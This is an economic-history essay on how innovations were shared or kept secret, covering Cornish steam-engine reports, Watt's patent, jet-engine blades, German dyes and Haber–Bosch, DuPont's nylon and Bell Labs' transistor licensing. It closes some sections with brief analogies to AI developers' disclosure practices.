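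The larger gains came from high-pressure steam. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built an engine at the Wheal Prosper mine that let in high-pressure steam for only part of the stroke. A valve then closed, and the expanding steam pushed the piston the rest of the way without using more coal. Trevithick did not patent this engine, and others copied it. Over the next three decades they raised the pressure, closed the valve earlier, enlarged the boilers and insulated the hot parts. The changes were so small and gradual that Pole found it difficult to say who had made which.

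The economist Robert Allen called this kind of progress "collective invention", meaning that rivals openly share their improvements and build on one another's. He found it among nineteenth-century ironmakers in Cleveland, in north-east England, who told competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces worked. Anyone could use what the Cleveland ironmakers and the Cornish engineers disclosed, whereas the private trades of know-how that sometimes take place between engineers at rival firms benefit only the participants.

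Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* dates the rapid progress of steam engines in Cornwall to between 1811 and about 1846. After that, the engines approached the limits of their design. Cornish mining also declined, so engineers had fewer new engines to try ideas on.

### Why sharing paid

Cornish mines bought steam engines rather than selling them, so a mine lost no customers when a neighbour copied its engine, and both mines spent less on coal. Mines were typically divided into 64 shares, and many investors held shares in several mines, so they gained when an improvement spread from one mine to another. More efficient pumps also raised the value of the ore still underground by making it cheaper to reach.

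The engineers had a different reason to share. They worked independently, and mine managers hired them for one engine at a time. An engineer whose engine had a high published duty could expect more work. Cornish engineers designed engines but left the manufacturing to others. Elsewhere in Britain, the company that manufactured an engine usually designed it too, so publishing the details would have helped its competitors.

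No theory could replace this pooled experience. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, although Lean's reports already showed engines above 80 million. Cornish engineers could not work out on paper whether a change would help, and a weakness might take months to appear even in a pump that ran day and night, so they could learn much faster from sixty engines than from one.

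Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell after 1812, mainly because patenting boomed everywhere else. Nuvolari, who counted patents by the inventor's address, found that Cornwall had 12 of the 128 granted up to 1812 (9.4%) and 9 of the 1,007 granted from 1813 to 1852 (0.9%). He takes this as evidence that Cornish engineers had come to prefer sharing, but they patented at a faster rate in the second period, with 9 patents in 40 years compared with 12 in more than a century.

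Individual cases support Nuvolari better. Arthur Woolf, who had patented a compound engine in 1804, tried to charge Cornish mines a share of their fuel savings, as Watt had done. Most waited to use the engine until the patent expired in 1818. Woolf left an important new valve unpatented in 1823. James Sims patented another compound engine in 1841. The first one built had the second-best duty in the *Reporter*, but most mine owners and engineers avoided the design because of the patent.

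Since careers depended on the published figures, engineers had a motive to inflate them. The historian Bridget Howard suspects that Woolf influenced Thomas Lean, one of Joel's sons, and that this was why Thomas's brother John started a separate report in 1827. Nuvolari checked the engines that moved to John's report and found that their duty did not change much over the following months, as it might have if Thomas had been falsifying it. In a public trial in 1825, a simpler and cheaper engine had done just as well as Woolf's. Engineers argued about the numbers often enough that committees of independent experts retested some engines. In 1847, a dissatisfied engineer, William West, moved all his engines to a rival publication. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, nevertheless considers the reports a good source on engine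 performance.

Publication did not persuade everyone outside Cornwall. Robert Armstrong, who defended the engines used in Lancashire's cotton mills, dismissed the Cornish figures in 1839 as "gross exaggerations" and put the true duty at about 30 million. A London waterworks bought a Cornish engine in 1838 only on condition that it averaged 90 million over a year, with a penalty if it failed. The mills also had practical reasons to wait, since coal was cheap in Lancashire and spinning machines needed a smoother motion than a Cornish pumping engine could provide.

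Steam users shared safety findings more cautiously than fuel figures. An association founded in Manchester in 1855 to prevent boiler explosions and save fuel took Lean's reports as its model. Members could read all the results, but the books identified each firm by number and named it only with its consent. Even so, only a small proportion of steam users joined. Mill owners had more to fear from a report of a dangerous boiler than Cornish mine owners had from a report of an engine that burned too much coal.

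### Did Watt's patent delay progress?

The patent years compare poorly with the rapid progress after 1811, and the economists Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, use them as an argument against patents in general. They think the patent probably delayed the mass adoption of steam engines, and suggest it may have set back the Industrial Revolution by a decade or two. They estimate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent was in force and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades afterwards. They think rivals held back their improvements until 1800 for fear of ending up like Hornblower. They also say that Boulton and Watt had broken even by 1783, so the firm did not need 17 more years of protection.

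Selgin and Turner (2006), in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist*, replied to an earlier version of Boldrin and Levine's argument and called it a distorted summary of the history. In *Watt, Again?*, they repeated much of the criticism after the 2008 version appeared. Nuvolari's account supports them on at least one point. Boldrin and Levine write that Boulton and Watt defeated Jonathan Hornblower in court, but the firm actually sued his brother Jabez. Jonathan's customers settled after the firm had won its other cases.

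The main disagreement is about high-pressure steam. In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011), Selgin and Turner accept that it developed only after Watt's patent expired, but attribute the delay to other causes, including a common belief that high pressure was too dangerous. They think the patent may even have helped, because an engine that releases its used steam into the air needs no condenser, which gave inventors a reason to try high pressure as a way around Watt's rights. Cornwall recorded no explosions between 1831 and 1850, so the fear proved excessive there, but it could still have discouraged people in the 1790s.

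Scholars also disagree about how much Watt's patent covered. *Intellectual Steam* (2010), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, explains Selgin and Turner's view that the law did not allow patents on general ideas, so Watt could protect only a specific technology, the condenser. Nuvolari reads the patent much more broadly. During the Bull case, Watt announced in the Bristol newspapers that it covered six features of the engine, and an engineer could hardly improve on Newcomen's design without using at least one of them. Such a warning could deter an inventor who could not afford a lawsuit, even if a judge might eventually have rejected his claim. Bottomley, in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, argues from archival evidence that the partners were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to grant licences.

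The duty figures don't fully support either side. Boldrin and Levine say that fuel efficiency rose fivefold between 1810 and 1835. But the average in Lean's reports rose only about two and a half times between 1812 and 1835, and the best engine's duty rose three and a half times from 1813. Getting close to five requires comparing an average early engine with the best later one. Efficiency also didn't rise sharply in the decade after 1800, when the patent no longer restricted anyone. Hornblower's difficulties do suggest that the patent held up at least one useful line of work, but that is a much smaller effect than delaying the Industrial Revolution by 20 years.

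### Why owning a jet engine is not enough

Jet-engine makers disclose a good deal about performance. Airlines know how much fuel an engine burns, and regulators publish its thrust and emissions. The makers are far more secretive about production, and they can sell an engine without revealing their methods because a buyer cannot easily work out how it was made.

The turbine blades are the best example. In a modern engine, they spin at high speed in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Air flowing through narrow channels inside each blade cools it, and a ceramic coating protects the surface. Manufacturers cast many of these blades as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because hot metal under stress tends to stretch and crack at the boundaries between crystals.

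To cast such a blade, a foundry first makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels. It moulds wax around the core, covers the wax with layers of ceramic, melts the wax out and pours in molten alloy under vacuum. It then draws the mould slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies from one end. A narrow spiral at that end lets only one crystal grow into the blade. Afterwards the foundry dissolves the core and heats the blade in timed stages to strengthen the alloy.

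A competitor can cut open a finished turbine blade, analyse the alloy and measure the cooling channels. But it can't tell from the blade how fast the foundry withdrew the mould from the furnace, how it kept the fragile core from moving, or how many blades the foundry threw away. Even with the right alloy, a competitor may produce mostly scrap if its settings are wrong. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and engineers learned it partly from failed castings.

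But a capable buyer can sometimes copy an engine. In 1946 Britain's Labour government let Rolls-Royce sell its Nene, then one of the world's most powerful jet engines, to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers took the engines apart and produced a copy, the RD-45, followed by an improved version, the VK-1. These engines powered the MiG-15 fighter, which was in combat against American aircraft over Korea by the end of 1950.

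The Soviet engineers still had to analyse the heat-resistant alloy in the turbine blades and develop an equivalent themselves. They succeeded partly because the Nene was simple by later standards, with solid blades that had no cooling channels. The Soviet Union also had its own jet engineers and had captured German engines and specialists. And an air force, unlike an airline, can accept an engine that wears out quickly or costs too much. The Nene sale is therefore better evidence of what a determined government with strong engineers can copy than of what an ordinary competitor can.

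The largest engines made by the American company GE have fan blades of carbon fibre and resin at the front, which are lighter than metal ones and must survive collisions with birds. Although blades of this kind had been flying on airliners since 1995, Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, set out in 2017 to obtain the technology from one of GE's engineers.

The engineer first accepted an invitation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, with his expenses paid. Xu later asked him for technical information and a list of the files on his work computer. By then the engineer was working with GE and the FBI, and he arranged to meet Xu in Belgium. Police arrested Xu there in April 2018, and Belgium extradited him to the United States. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in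 prison in 2022.

The case suggests that China had not learned everything it wanted to know from two decades of access to the finished blades. It is not conclusive, since spying may have seemed quicker or cheaper than reverse engineering. But Xu asked for designs and files, and he tried to get them through someone who worked on the engines.

Engine makers keep their production methods secret, but the causes of accidents can still be made public. After an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart in 2010, Australian investigators traced the failure to a badly machined oil pipe inside the Rolls-Royce engine and published their findings. Other airlines and regulators could respond to the danger without learning how to build the engine.

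For AI, the Cornish reports are a precedent for sharing benchmark results, if someone independent runs the tests and can investigate suspicious scores. They are a weaker precedent for sharing training methods, because the mines did not sell engines, while frontier AI developers sell models. Jet engine makers are a closer comparison, since they sell the product and keep the process secret, as some developers of open-weight models also do. The Nene shows that a skilled rival may copy the product anyway, and the Xu case suggests that spies will try to get the secret process from the developer's staff.

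## Dyes, ammonia and nylon

For most of history, buyers could not learn how to dye cloth by studying a dyed piece, just as buyers today cannot learn how to make a turbine blade by studying one. Dyers in the Indus Valley were producing a bright, lasting red from the madder plant around 4,000 years ago. European dyers grew the same plant but could not match the colour. *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (Moser, 2007) describes a recipe of 30 secret steps, which used rancid oil, sheep dung and ox blood. In 1579 an English dyer, Morgan Hubblethorne, travelled to Persia to spy out the method, but Europeans were still failing to copy it in 1840.

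Chemists then made this kind of secret much harder to keep. In 1869 Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann synthesised alizarin, one of the main colouring substances in madder. Factories could now make from coal tar a dye that had come from farmed plants, and German firms did so better than anyone else. ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008) puts their share of the world's synthetic dyes at about 50% in 1870 and 85% in 1900. Britain and the United States had cheaper raw materials and larger home markets, so these advantages cannot explain Germany's lead.

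### How German dye makers hid what they patented

Germany had no national patent law until 1877, and its dye makers freely copied new processes. *Creating the Invisible Hand* (Gilgen, 2011) examines why some of the industry's leaders then lobbied against strong protection for inventions like their own. Adolf von Brüning of the dye maker Hoechst wanted the new law to exclude chemistry, although his firm held important patents abroad. He pointed to France, where patents on chemical products had blocked later inventors.

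Brüning also thought the public would get little in return for granting patents, since chemists could already analyse any new substance. August Wilhelm Hofmann, a leading chemist, had shown this by working out the composition of products sold by BASF, another dye maker, and publishing it. When critics complained, Hofmann replied that anyone who sells a secret substance is setting other chemists a riddle and should expect them to solve it.

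Brüning may have had a more selfish reason too. Gilgen suggests that producing a dye on an industrial scale was harder than discovering it, so a large firm had little to fear from an independent inventor unless the inventor held a patent.

The 1877 law was a compromise that allowed patents on chemical processes but not on chemical products. Legislators rejected a full exemption for chemicals because they feared that firms would become more secretive. A firm that patented one way of making a dye could not stop a rival from selling the same dye made in another way. Each firm therefore had a reason to keep looking for better processes and to patent as many as it could.

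The dye makers patented on a large scale. *Patents, Licensing, and Market Structure in the Chemical Industry* (Arora, 1996) reports that Germany granted 12,128 chemical patents between 1877 and 1904, and that 59% of them concerned dyeing, bleaching, colours or varnishes. By the end of the century, Bayer, BASF and Hoechst together held about two-thirds of the German-owned chemical patents in the United States.

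Competitors learned less from these patents than one might expect. Arora, drawing on the historians David Hounshell and John Smith, describes several ways firms hid the useful information. A firm could patent the separate compounds in a dye and keep the mixture secret. It could also patent a group of compounds, only a few of which worked as dyes, so that a rival would have to test them all. German firms also took out misleading "evasion" patents, and often left out practical details such as how to grind and mix the ingredients. Competitors struggled to tell which patents belonged to which dye on the market, and the dyes they could not identify often sold for 40 to 50% more than standard colours.

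The law made this easier. Firms could not patent a dye's composition, so they had no reason to state it. The duty to describe an invention fully also seems to have been much weaker than today.

Arora thinks the choice between patenting and secrecy depended partly on how well chemists understood an invention. If they had found a recipe by trial and error and did not know why it worked, they could claim only that recipe. The patent would give rivals a lot of information but do little to stop them from using a slight variation. If theory explained the result, the patent could cover more.

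BASF's process for making ammonia, the starting point for fertiliser and explosives, involved both kinds of knowledge. The process combines hydrogen with nitrogen from the air: N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃. High pressure favours ammonia because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two. Low temperature also favours ammonia because the reaction gives off heat, but in the cold the reaction is far too slow. A catalyst speeds it up, so a plant can run at a temperature low enough for a useful share of the gas to turn into ammonia.

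Fritz Haber, a professor in Karlsruhe, could use thermodynamics to find a suitable temperature and pressure for making ammonia, but he could not predict from theory which cheap material would work as a catalyst and last. A team at BASF tested thousands of mixtures before it settled on iron with small amounts of other substances. Carl Bosch, also at BASF, led the effort to scale up Haber's experiment to factory production, and the method became known as the Haber–Bosch process.

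BASF protected the process with more than 200 patents. They covered the apparatus, temperatures and pressures but avoided details of the catalyst and how to prepare it, so a competitor could learn a lot about the plant and still be unable to run one. Some technical reports on open-weight AI models similarly omit details of the training data.

### Evidence from the world's fairs

Patent records contain only what someone chose to patent, so they cannot show how much inventors kept secret. Catalogues of world's fairs list both patented and unpatented inventions. In *Innovation without Patents*, Moser (2012) used catalogues from the fairs in London (1851), Philadelphia (1876), Chicago (1893) and San Francisco (1915) to compile data on more than 8,000 British and American innovations.

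Committees had selected the exhibits for being new and useful, whether or not they had patents. The 1851 catalogue shows which British exhibits were patented. For American exhibits, Moser searched the patent records for each exhibitor's name and a related invention.

In 1851, 89% of the British exhibits had no patent. The cost of patents explains little of this. In 2000 prices, a British inventor paid up to $37,000 in fees and an American $618, but 85% of American exhibits also had no patent. The industry mattered far more. Among British exhibits, 30% of manufacturing machines had patents but only 5% of chemicals.

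Chemists later began to patent more of their inventions. Moser, in *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, reports that the share of American chemical exhibits with patents rose from zero in 1851 to 5% in 1876, 19% in 1893 and 20% in 1915. For manufacturing machinery, the share stayed between 44% and 49%. Machine inventors had always needed patents because rivals could take their machines apart. Chemists had relied on secrecy until rivals could analyse their products. Moser gives particular weight to the periodic table, which Dmitri Mendeleev published in 1869.

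Better analysis is a convincing explanation, but the periodic table probably contributed only a little to it, at least for dyes. Most dyes consist largely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. To copy one, a chemist had to know how these atoms were arranged, and the theory of molecular structure, which developed in the same years, helped more with that.

Companies' share of American chemical exhibits also grew, from 15% in 1851 to 85% in 1915, according to the 2007 version of Moser's study. Companies may have been more willing than individual chemists to pay for patents and lawsuits. The samples are small, too. The 2007 version, which found slightly lower patenting rates, had only 63 American chemical exhibits for 1893, about ten of them with patents.

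Inventors who relied on secrecy may have avoided the fairs, in which case the true share of innovations with patents was even lower. Some exhibited only the product, such as a Danish firm that sent samples of glazed paper to London in 1851 but not its glazing machine.

If patents reveal more than secrecy does, the shift toward patenting in chemistry should have helped knowledge spread. Moser (2011), in *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, found that American chemical innovation did become less geographically concentrated after patenting increased. But the German dye patents show that a firm could patent an invention and still keep much of it secret.

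### The seized patents

During the First World War, American companies found out how much they could learn from German patents. In 1914 the United States imported 90% of its indigo from Germany. Britain's naval blockade cut off the supply, and the price rose from 20 cents a pound to nearly 70 cents in 1917.

In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. A week before the armistice, Congress authorised the government to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed them to American firms at low rates. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, count more than 4,500 confiscated chemical patents and find that 326 firms licensed 727 of them.

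The licences removed the legal obstacle, but American companies still struggled to make the products. By late 1919, they could make only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired Bayer's machines as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The American authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

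In 1923 Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cinchophen by following the confiscated patents and failed. He did this during a lawsuit over the government's sale of the patents, in which one side stood to gain by showing that they were worth little. But American firms had similar trouble outside the lawsuit, taking nearly a decade to reproduce the Haber–Bosch process.

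DuPont, an American explosives company that took up dye-making during the war, had more help than most companies. In 1916 it made an agreement with Levinstein, a British firm that had bought a confiscated Hoechst plant and knew how to make indigo, but DuPont's first indigo came out green. By 1919 DuPont had spent $11 million on dyes and had access to the German patents. It still needed chemists from German companies, and recruited them secretly, in violation of trade secrecy laws, at ten to fifteen times their old salaries. Hounshell and Smith conclude that they definitely helped DuPont become a profitable dye maker.

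The licences did help American inventors in the long run. Moser and Voena studied 128,953 American patents from 1875 to 1939, in 19 classes of organic chemistry. The patent office divides these classes into 7,248 narrow subclasses, and 336 of them included at least one licensed German patent. If licensing encouraged invention, American inventors should have increased their patenting more in those 336 fields than in the others. In simplified form, the study estimated this equation:

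*P* = β × *L* × *A* + γ × *F* + subclass effect + year effect

*P* is the number of patents that American inventors received in a given subclass and year. *L* is 1 for subclasses with a licensed patent and 0 for others, *A* is 1 for years after 1918 and 0 before, and *F* is the number of patents that foreigners received. The subclass effect accounts for lasting differences between fields, and the year effect accounts for anything that changed all of chemistry at once, such as better education. β is the remaining increase associated with licensing.

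The more cautious of two basic estimates of β is 0.151 patents per subclass a year. The average subclass had 0.619 patents a year after the war, so this is an increase of about 24%, though Moser and Voena summarise their findings as about 20%. Across all 336 subclasses, that is roughly 51 patents a year. The number of separate inventions must be smaller, because many patents belong to several subclasses.

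American firms chose which patents to license and may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Several checks make this less likely. Before the war, American patenting had followed similar trends in licensed and unlicensed subclasses. French inventors, who could not get licences, did not patent more in the licensed fields afterwards. Licensing also made a difference within indigo, where every firm faced the same wartime shortage. However, when Moser and Voena used only the primary subclass of each patent, the increase was 8% and not statistically significant, although additional licences in a subclass still had a clear effect.

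Although the German patents were poor instructions, the timing of the increase in American patents suggests that the licences encouraged firms to learn for themselves. A licence gave a firm the right to sell a German product, which made it worth spending years learning how to make it. Chemists who had learned this could then invent improvements of their own. The increase first became statistically significant among patents granted in 1927, and reached its full size in the early 1930s. Since the patent office took two or three years to grant a patent, most of the new inventions date from about 1928 onwards, at least six years after most firms had obtained their licences. After 1932 the licensed fields produced at least 40% more American patents than they otherwise would have.

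DuPont's patents fit the explanation that its chemists learned mainly by making the products themselves. Each additional licence DuPont held was associated with an increase in its patenting about four times as large as the increase associated with a licence held by another firm. However, DuPont may have chosen licences in fields it was already researching, so Moser and Voena do not treat this comparison as proof of cause and effect.

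Tariffs and chemists hired from Germany probably also helped American firms catch up, in licensed and unlicensed fields alike. The 20% comes from comparing those fields, so it leaves out gains they shared.

The seizure does not seem to have discouraged German inventors. Moser's review cites a later study by Baten, Moser and Bianchi, which found that compulsory licensing was associated with a 28% increase in patenting by German inventors. Some of the additional patents were low-quality, perhaps because firms were trying to keep American competitors out of fields they had recently entered, but high-value patents also rose by 17%. However, this was a single wartime seizure, and firms that expected governments to take their patents regularly might do less research or keep more of it secret.

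### DuPont and nylon

In 1927 DuPont began funding basic science, and the next year it hired Wallace Carothers, a young chemist from Harvard. He studied polymers, long molecules made of many small units, and published much of what he found.

In 1936 Carothers published a formula for the length of these molecules. If the ingredients are evenly balanced and a share *p* of their reactive ends have joined up, the average chain has 1/(1 − *p*) units. At 95% the average is only 20 units, while at 99% it is 100. Strong fibres need long chains, so a manufacturer must start with very pure ingredients and run the reaction almost to completion. Other chemists could learn this from Carothers's paper, but not how to do it in a factory.

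DuPont was more careful about products. In 1930 Julian Hill, who worked with Carothers, found that he could draw a polyester into strong threads. The company applied for a patent in July 1931, and the two chemists described the fibres at a scientific meeting that September. DuPont probably lost little by letting them speak, because these early polyesters melted too easily to be very useful in clothing.

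DuPont kept quiet about nylon for much longer. Carothers's team first made it in February 1935, and the company spent the next few years working out how to manufacture it. DuPont filed a central patent application in April 1937. The American patent office then kept applications confidential until it granted a patent, so competitors could not read this one until September 1938. DuPont announced nylon the following month.

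By then a German competitor had made a similar fibre. Carothers had reported in 1930 that the chemical caprolactam would not form a polymer. In January 1938 Paul Schlack found a way to make it do so. He was a chemist at IG Farben, which Bayer, BASF and Hoechst had formed with other firms in 1925. Carothers's published work had shown Schlack what kind of molecule to aim for and a route that DuPont had dismissed, so DuPont's silence about its own process could not stop him.

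DuPont shared some of its methods with the British company ICI under a long-standing agreement to exchange patents and know-how, with compensation for what each side contributed. ICI obtained the basic patent on a better polyester, but DuPont knew more about turning molten polymer into fibre, and the two licensed their technology to each other. Unlike the Cornish engine reports, this exchange was closed to everyone else.

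After the Second World War, parts of the chemical industry became less secretive about their methods. Specialised engineering firms began to design plants for others and license the processes they developed. They did not make chemicals, so keeping a process secret would have earned them nothing. Advances in chemical engineering also made it easier to describe a process precisely, and therefore to patent it and teach it to a buyer. A newcomer could now buy the kind of know-how that BASF had once withheld. The number of American ammonia producers rose from 12 in 1947 to 42 in 1961, according to figures in Arora's paper, though fast-growing demand explains some of that increase.

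In the 1960s, DuPont's scientists published more papers in the American Chemical Society's journals than MIT and Caltech combined, according to Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the industrial R&D lab* (2020). But the company withheld much of what it learned about the harms of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon.

DuPont hoped that all this research would produce another nylon, but few of its later products came close. It lost about $100 million on Corfam, a synthetic leather, before giving up on it in 1971. Antitrust policy may also have contributed to the central laboratory's growth and later decline. According to Works in Progress, Arora and colleagues argue that companies invest more in their own research when regulators make it hard to buy other firms. American enforcement weakened from the 1980s, which reduced this incentive to keep a large laboratory. In 2016, as DuPont prepared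 to merge with Dow, it cut its central research and folded what was left into a smaller organisation.

DuPont's decline as a publisher is a poor precedent for frontier AI developers because DuPont was cutting its research, while AI developers have withheld more of their methods as they spent more on research. DuPont's silence about nylon between 1935 and 1938 is a closer precedent, though the company ended that silence once it had its patents.

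## The transistor at Bell Labs

DuPont said nothing about nylon for more than three years, but Bell Telephone Laboratories announced the transistor after about six months. Bell Labs then taught other companies, including some competitors, how to make it.

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone network. It employed 6,000 people in 1950, about a third of them scientists and engineers. Relatively few did the research that made it famous. Noll (2015) writes in *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories* that the research area made up only 10% of the organisation.

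### Six months of secrecy

A transistor lets a small electrical signal control a larger current, so it can amplify sound or work as a switch. Earlier equipment did this with vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often burned out. Bell Labs physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain demonstrated the first transistor on 23 December 1947. It had two metal contacts very close together on a piece of germanium.

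Mervin Kelly, a senior manager, declared the transistor "Bell Labs confidential" and gave the work a code name. *The Break from Bell* (Hoddeson, 2002) compares Kelly's rules to those of the Manhattan Project. Bardeen's wife Jane had already written to her parents about the invention, and had to ask them to keep quiet until the lawyers had finished.

Kelly told Bardeen and Brattain to drop everything else and help draft the patents. Their colleague William Shockley wanted a broad patent in his own name on the idea of controlling a current with an electric field. Bell's lawyers found that a physicist in Leipzig, Julius Lilienfeld, had patented this idea in 1930. They instead based the application on Bardeen and Brattain's design, which worked differently.

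The delay worried both inventors, because physicists at Purdue University were studying germanium too. In January 1948 one of them, Seymour Benzer, suggested to Brattain that somebody should try placing a second contact close to the first. Brattain said it might be a very good experiment and quickly walked away. Bray (1997), who was in the Purdue group, confirms that the inventors feared losing priority and attributes the delay to Bell's patent procedures. A team in Paris applied for a patent on a similar device in August 1948. If Bell had waited as long as DuPont did with nylon, somebody else would probably have announced the transistor first.

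Bell also had to consider that the armed forces might want to classify the invention. This was a realistic worry, because wartime secrecy orders had delayed 27 earlier patents by the researchers involved (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, 2021). Bardeen and Brattain sent a letter about the transistor to *Physical Review*, but asked the editor to hold it until Bell knew what the military would do.

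On 23 June 1948 Bell's director of research, Ralph Bown, showed the transistor to military officers and told them that the press would see it the next week. According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), he did not ask for permission, so that the officers would have to raise secrecy themselves. Some of them favoured secrecy, but nobody objected to the press showing. Hoddeson describes a more conventional process, in which Bell waited for military clearance and received it in June.

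Bell had filed the main patent application on 17 June. It held its press conference on 30 June, and *Physical Review* published the letter on 15 July, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*. The patent did not appear until October 1950, so competitors could read the letter more than two years earlier. Brattain recalled that radio hobbyists soon built their own transistors. It was fairly easy to make one that worked but hard to make thousands that behaved alike.

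### Teaching the licensees

Bell held its first transistor symposium in September 1951, mainly for the military and its contractors. Bell Telephone Record's *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951) counts nearly 300 guests over five days. More than 100 came from the armed forces and government agencies, nearly 100 from industry, and others from about twenty universities. Every guest had to be an American citizen or have military clearance, because the material was "restricted".

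The talks covered the theory of transistors, the behaviour of experimental ones, and circuits for amplifiers, telephones and computers. None of the listed titles concerned manufacturing. An engineer from Hughes Aircraft recalls in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell shared its processing secrets only with companies that bought a licence.

A licence required a $25,000 advance, which Bell credited against future royalties. The royalty was 5% of a transistor's selling price in 1950 and 2% from 1953. The advance covered royalties on the first $500,000 of sales at 5%, or the first $1.25 million at 2%. Hearing-aid makers paid no royalties, in tribute to Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people.

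In April 1952 Bell held a second symposium, this time for licensees. Published attendance figures range from 20 to 40 companies. Bell's history, quoted by the trade site EEJournal, lists 26 American and 14 foreign licensees. They sent more than 100 people to the nine-day symposium, which included a visit to the transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, run by AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, the guests came from large firms such as General Electric and RCA, and from Texas Instruments, which was then small.

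The licensees needed these lessons because the patents described the transistor and how it worked, but not how to manufacture it. Bell had filed the main application before it knew how to make transistors in quantity. Since then its engineers had learned to grow large single crystals, form junctions inside them, prepare their surfaces and attach the wires.

They had also developed zone refining, a way to purify germanium that Bell kept secret for almost two years. A heater melts a narrow band of a germanium bar and moves slowly along it. Most impurities stay in the molten part, so the heater sweeps them toward one end, which the operator cuts off. Repeating this makes the rest of the bar even purer. Transistor makers need such purity because a trace of the wrong element changes how germanium conducts electricity.

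Unlike the American firms that licensed the seized German patents, Bell's licensees got the know-how along with the patent rights. They still had to work to absorb it. SMECC's *Duplicating Ma Bell's Cooking* describes how Hughes, for example, set up a special team to do this. Bell also put much of the material into books, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook".

Nagler and colleagues tried to measure how much the licences and lessons helped. They counted how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents, and compared this with citations to similar patents held by other companies. The comparison patents were from the same year and technical field, and had been cited equally often before 1952. From 1953 on, the transistor patents gained extra citations equal to about 135% of the comparison patents' average.

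Citations increased by 612% among companies that had attended a symposium and by 99% among the rest. This does not prove that the lectures caused the larger increase, since the most interested companies were also the most likely to attend. Companies that had not attended still accounted for about two-thirds of the additional citations, so an inventor could evidently build on the transistor without hearing Bell's lectures. But a company could cite a transistor patent after designing a radio around transistors it had bought. The lectures may have mattered more to companies that wanted to make transistors themselves.

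Nagler and colleagues also acknowledge that hardly any other patents are comparable to the transistor patents. As a check, they compared citations to the same transistor patents from different industries, and again found a strong increase. They could not tell whether the licences led to inventions that would never otherwise have been made or only led to inventions being made sooner.

### Why AT&T could afford to share

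AT&T controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones, and its operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric. A company that learned to make transistors could sell radios or hearing aids, but it could hardly take telephone customers away from AT&T. If that company found a way to make transistors cheaper or more reliable, AT&T's network would benefit. AT&T was in a similar position to the Cornish mine owners, who used steam engines but did not sell them.

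Regulation made AT&T's income more secure. The government let it earn a set rate of return on its investments, so it did not depend on profits from selling transistors. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) think this also left AT&T with little reason to cut its research when it later lost control of its patents.

Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell, argued that AT&T would also gain from other companies' advances, and Kelly agreed. No single laboratory could explore every use of the transistor or solve every manufacturing problem.

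The military wanted several suppliers and was willing to pay for transistors while they were still expensive. By 1952, Western Electric and a few other firms had made about 90,000 of the early type, mostly for military customers. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*, the federal government bought 38% of all American semiconductor devices in 1955 and 48% in 1960. New manufacturers could therefore find a buyer before the civilian market had grown.

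AT&T also had a political reason to be generous. In January 1949 the government sued to separate it from Western Electric, complaining among other things that AT&T refused to license patents. High prices for transistor licences would have strengthened the government's case. The lawsuit probably influenced the terms of the licences, but it cannot explain why Bell announced the transistor, because the announcement came six months before the suit.

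In its complaint, the government accused AT&T of withholding basic vacuum-tube patents from the telegraph industry, which competed with the telephone. This contradicts *History of Computer Communications*, which suggests that openness was simply AT&T's usual practice. AT&T seems to have shared most readily where sharing did not threaten its main business.

### The 1956 consent decree

In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents if it could keep Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against breaking up the company. AT&T and the government settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. AT&T had to license its existing patents without royalties to almost anyone who asked, and its later patents for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The free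 licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

Investors apparently thought this was a good deal for AT&T. Its shares gained about 11% relative to other leading companies in early 1954, when the settlement began to take shape. AT&T was still reluctant to give patents away. In 1955, once it knew that patents published before a cut-off date would become free, it began to delay its pending applications at the patent office.

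Watzinger and colleagues examined whether the decree helped other inventors. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from the same years and technical fields that had received the same number of citations up to 1949.

Before 1955, other companies cited each Bell patent an average of 0.179 times a year. The average for the comparison patents then fell by 0.064, as usually happens when patents get older. Without the decree, Bell's average should have fallen to 0.179 − 0.064 = 0.115. It fell only to 0.135, 17% higher than expected. If the other Bell patents gained as much, the decree led to about 940 additional citations in six years, or roughly one for every eight patents.

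Citations began to rise in 1955, before the decree, but companies could already have known that licensing was coming. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which had earlier agreements with AT&T and gained nothing from the free licences, did not cite Bell's patents more often. This makes it less likely that the rise only reflected a boom in Bell's fields.

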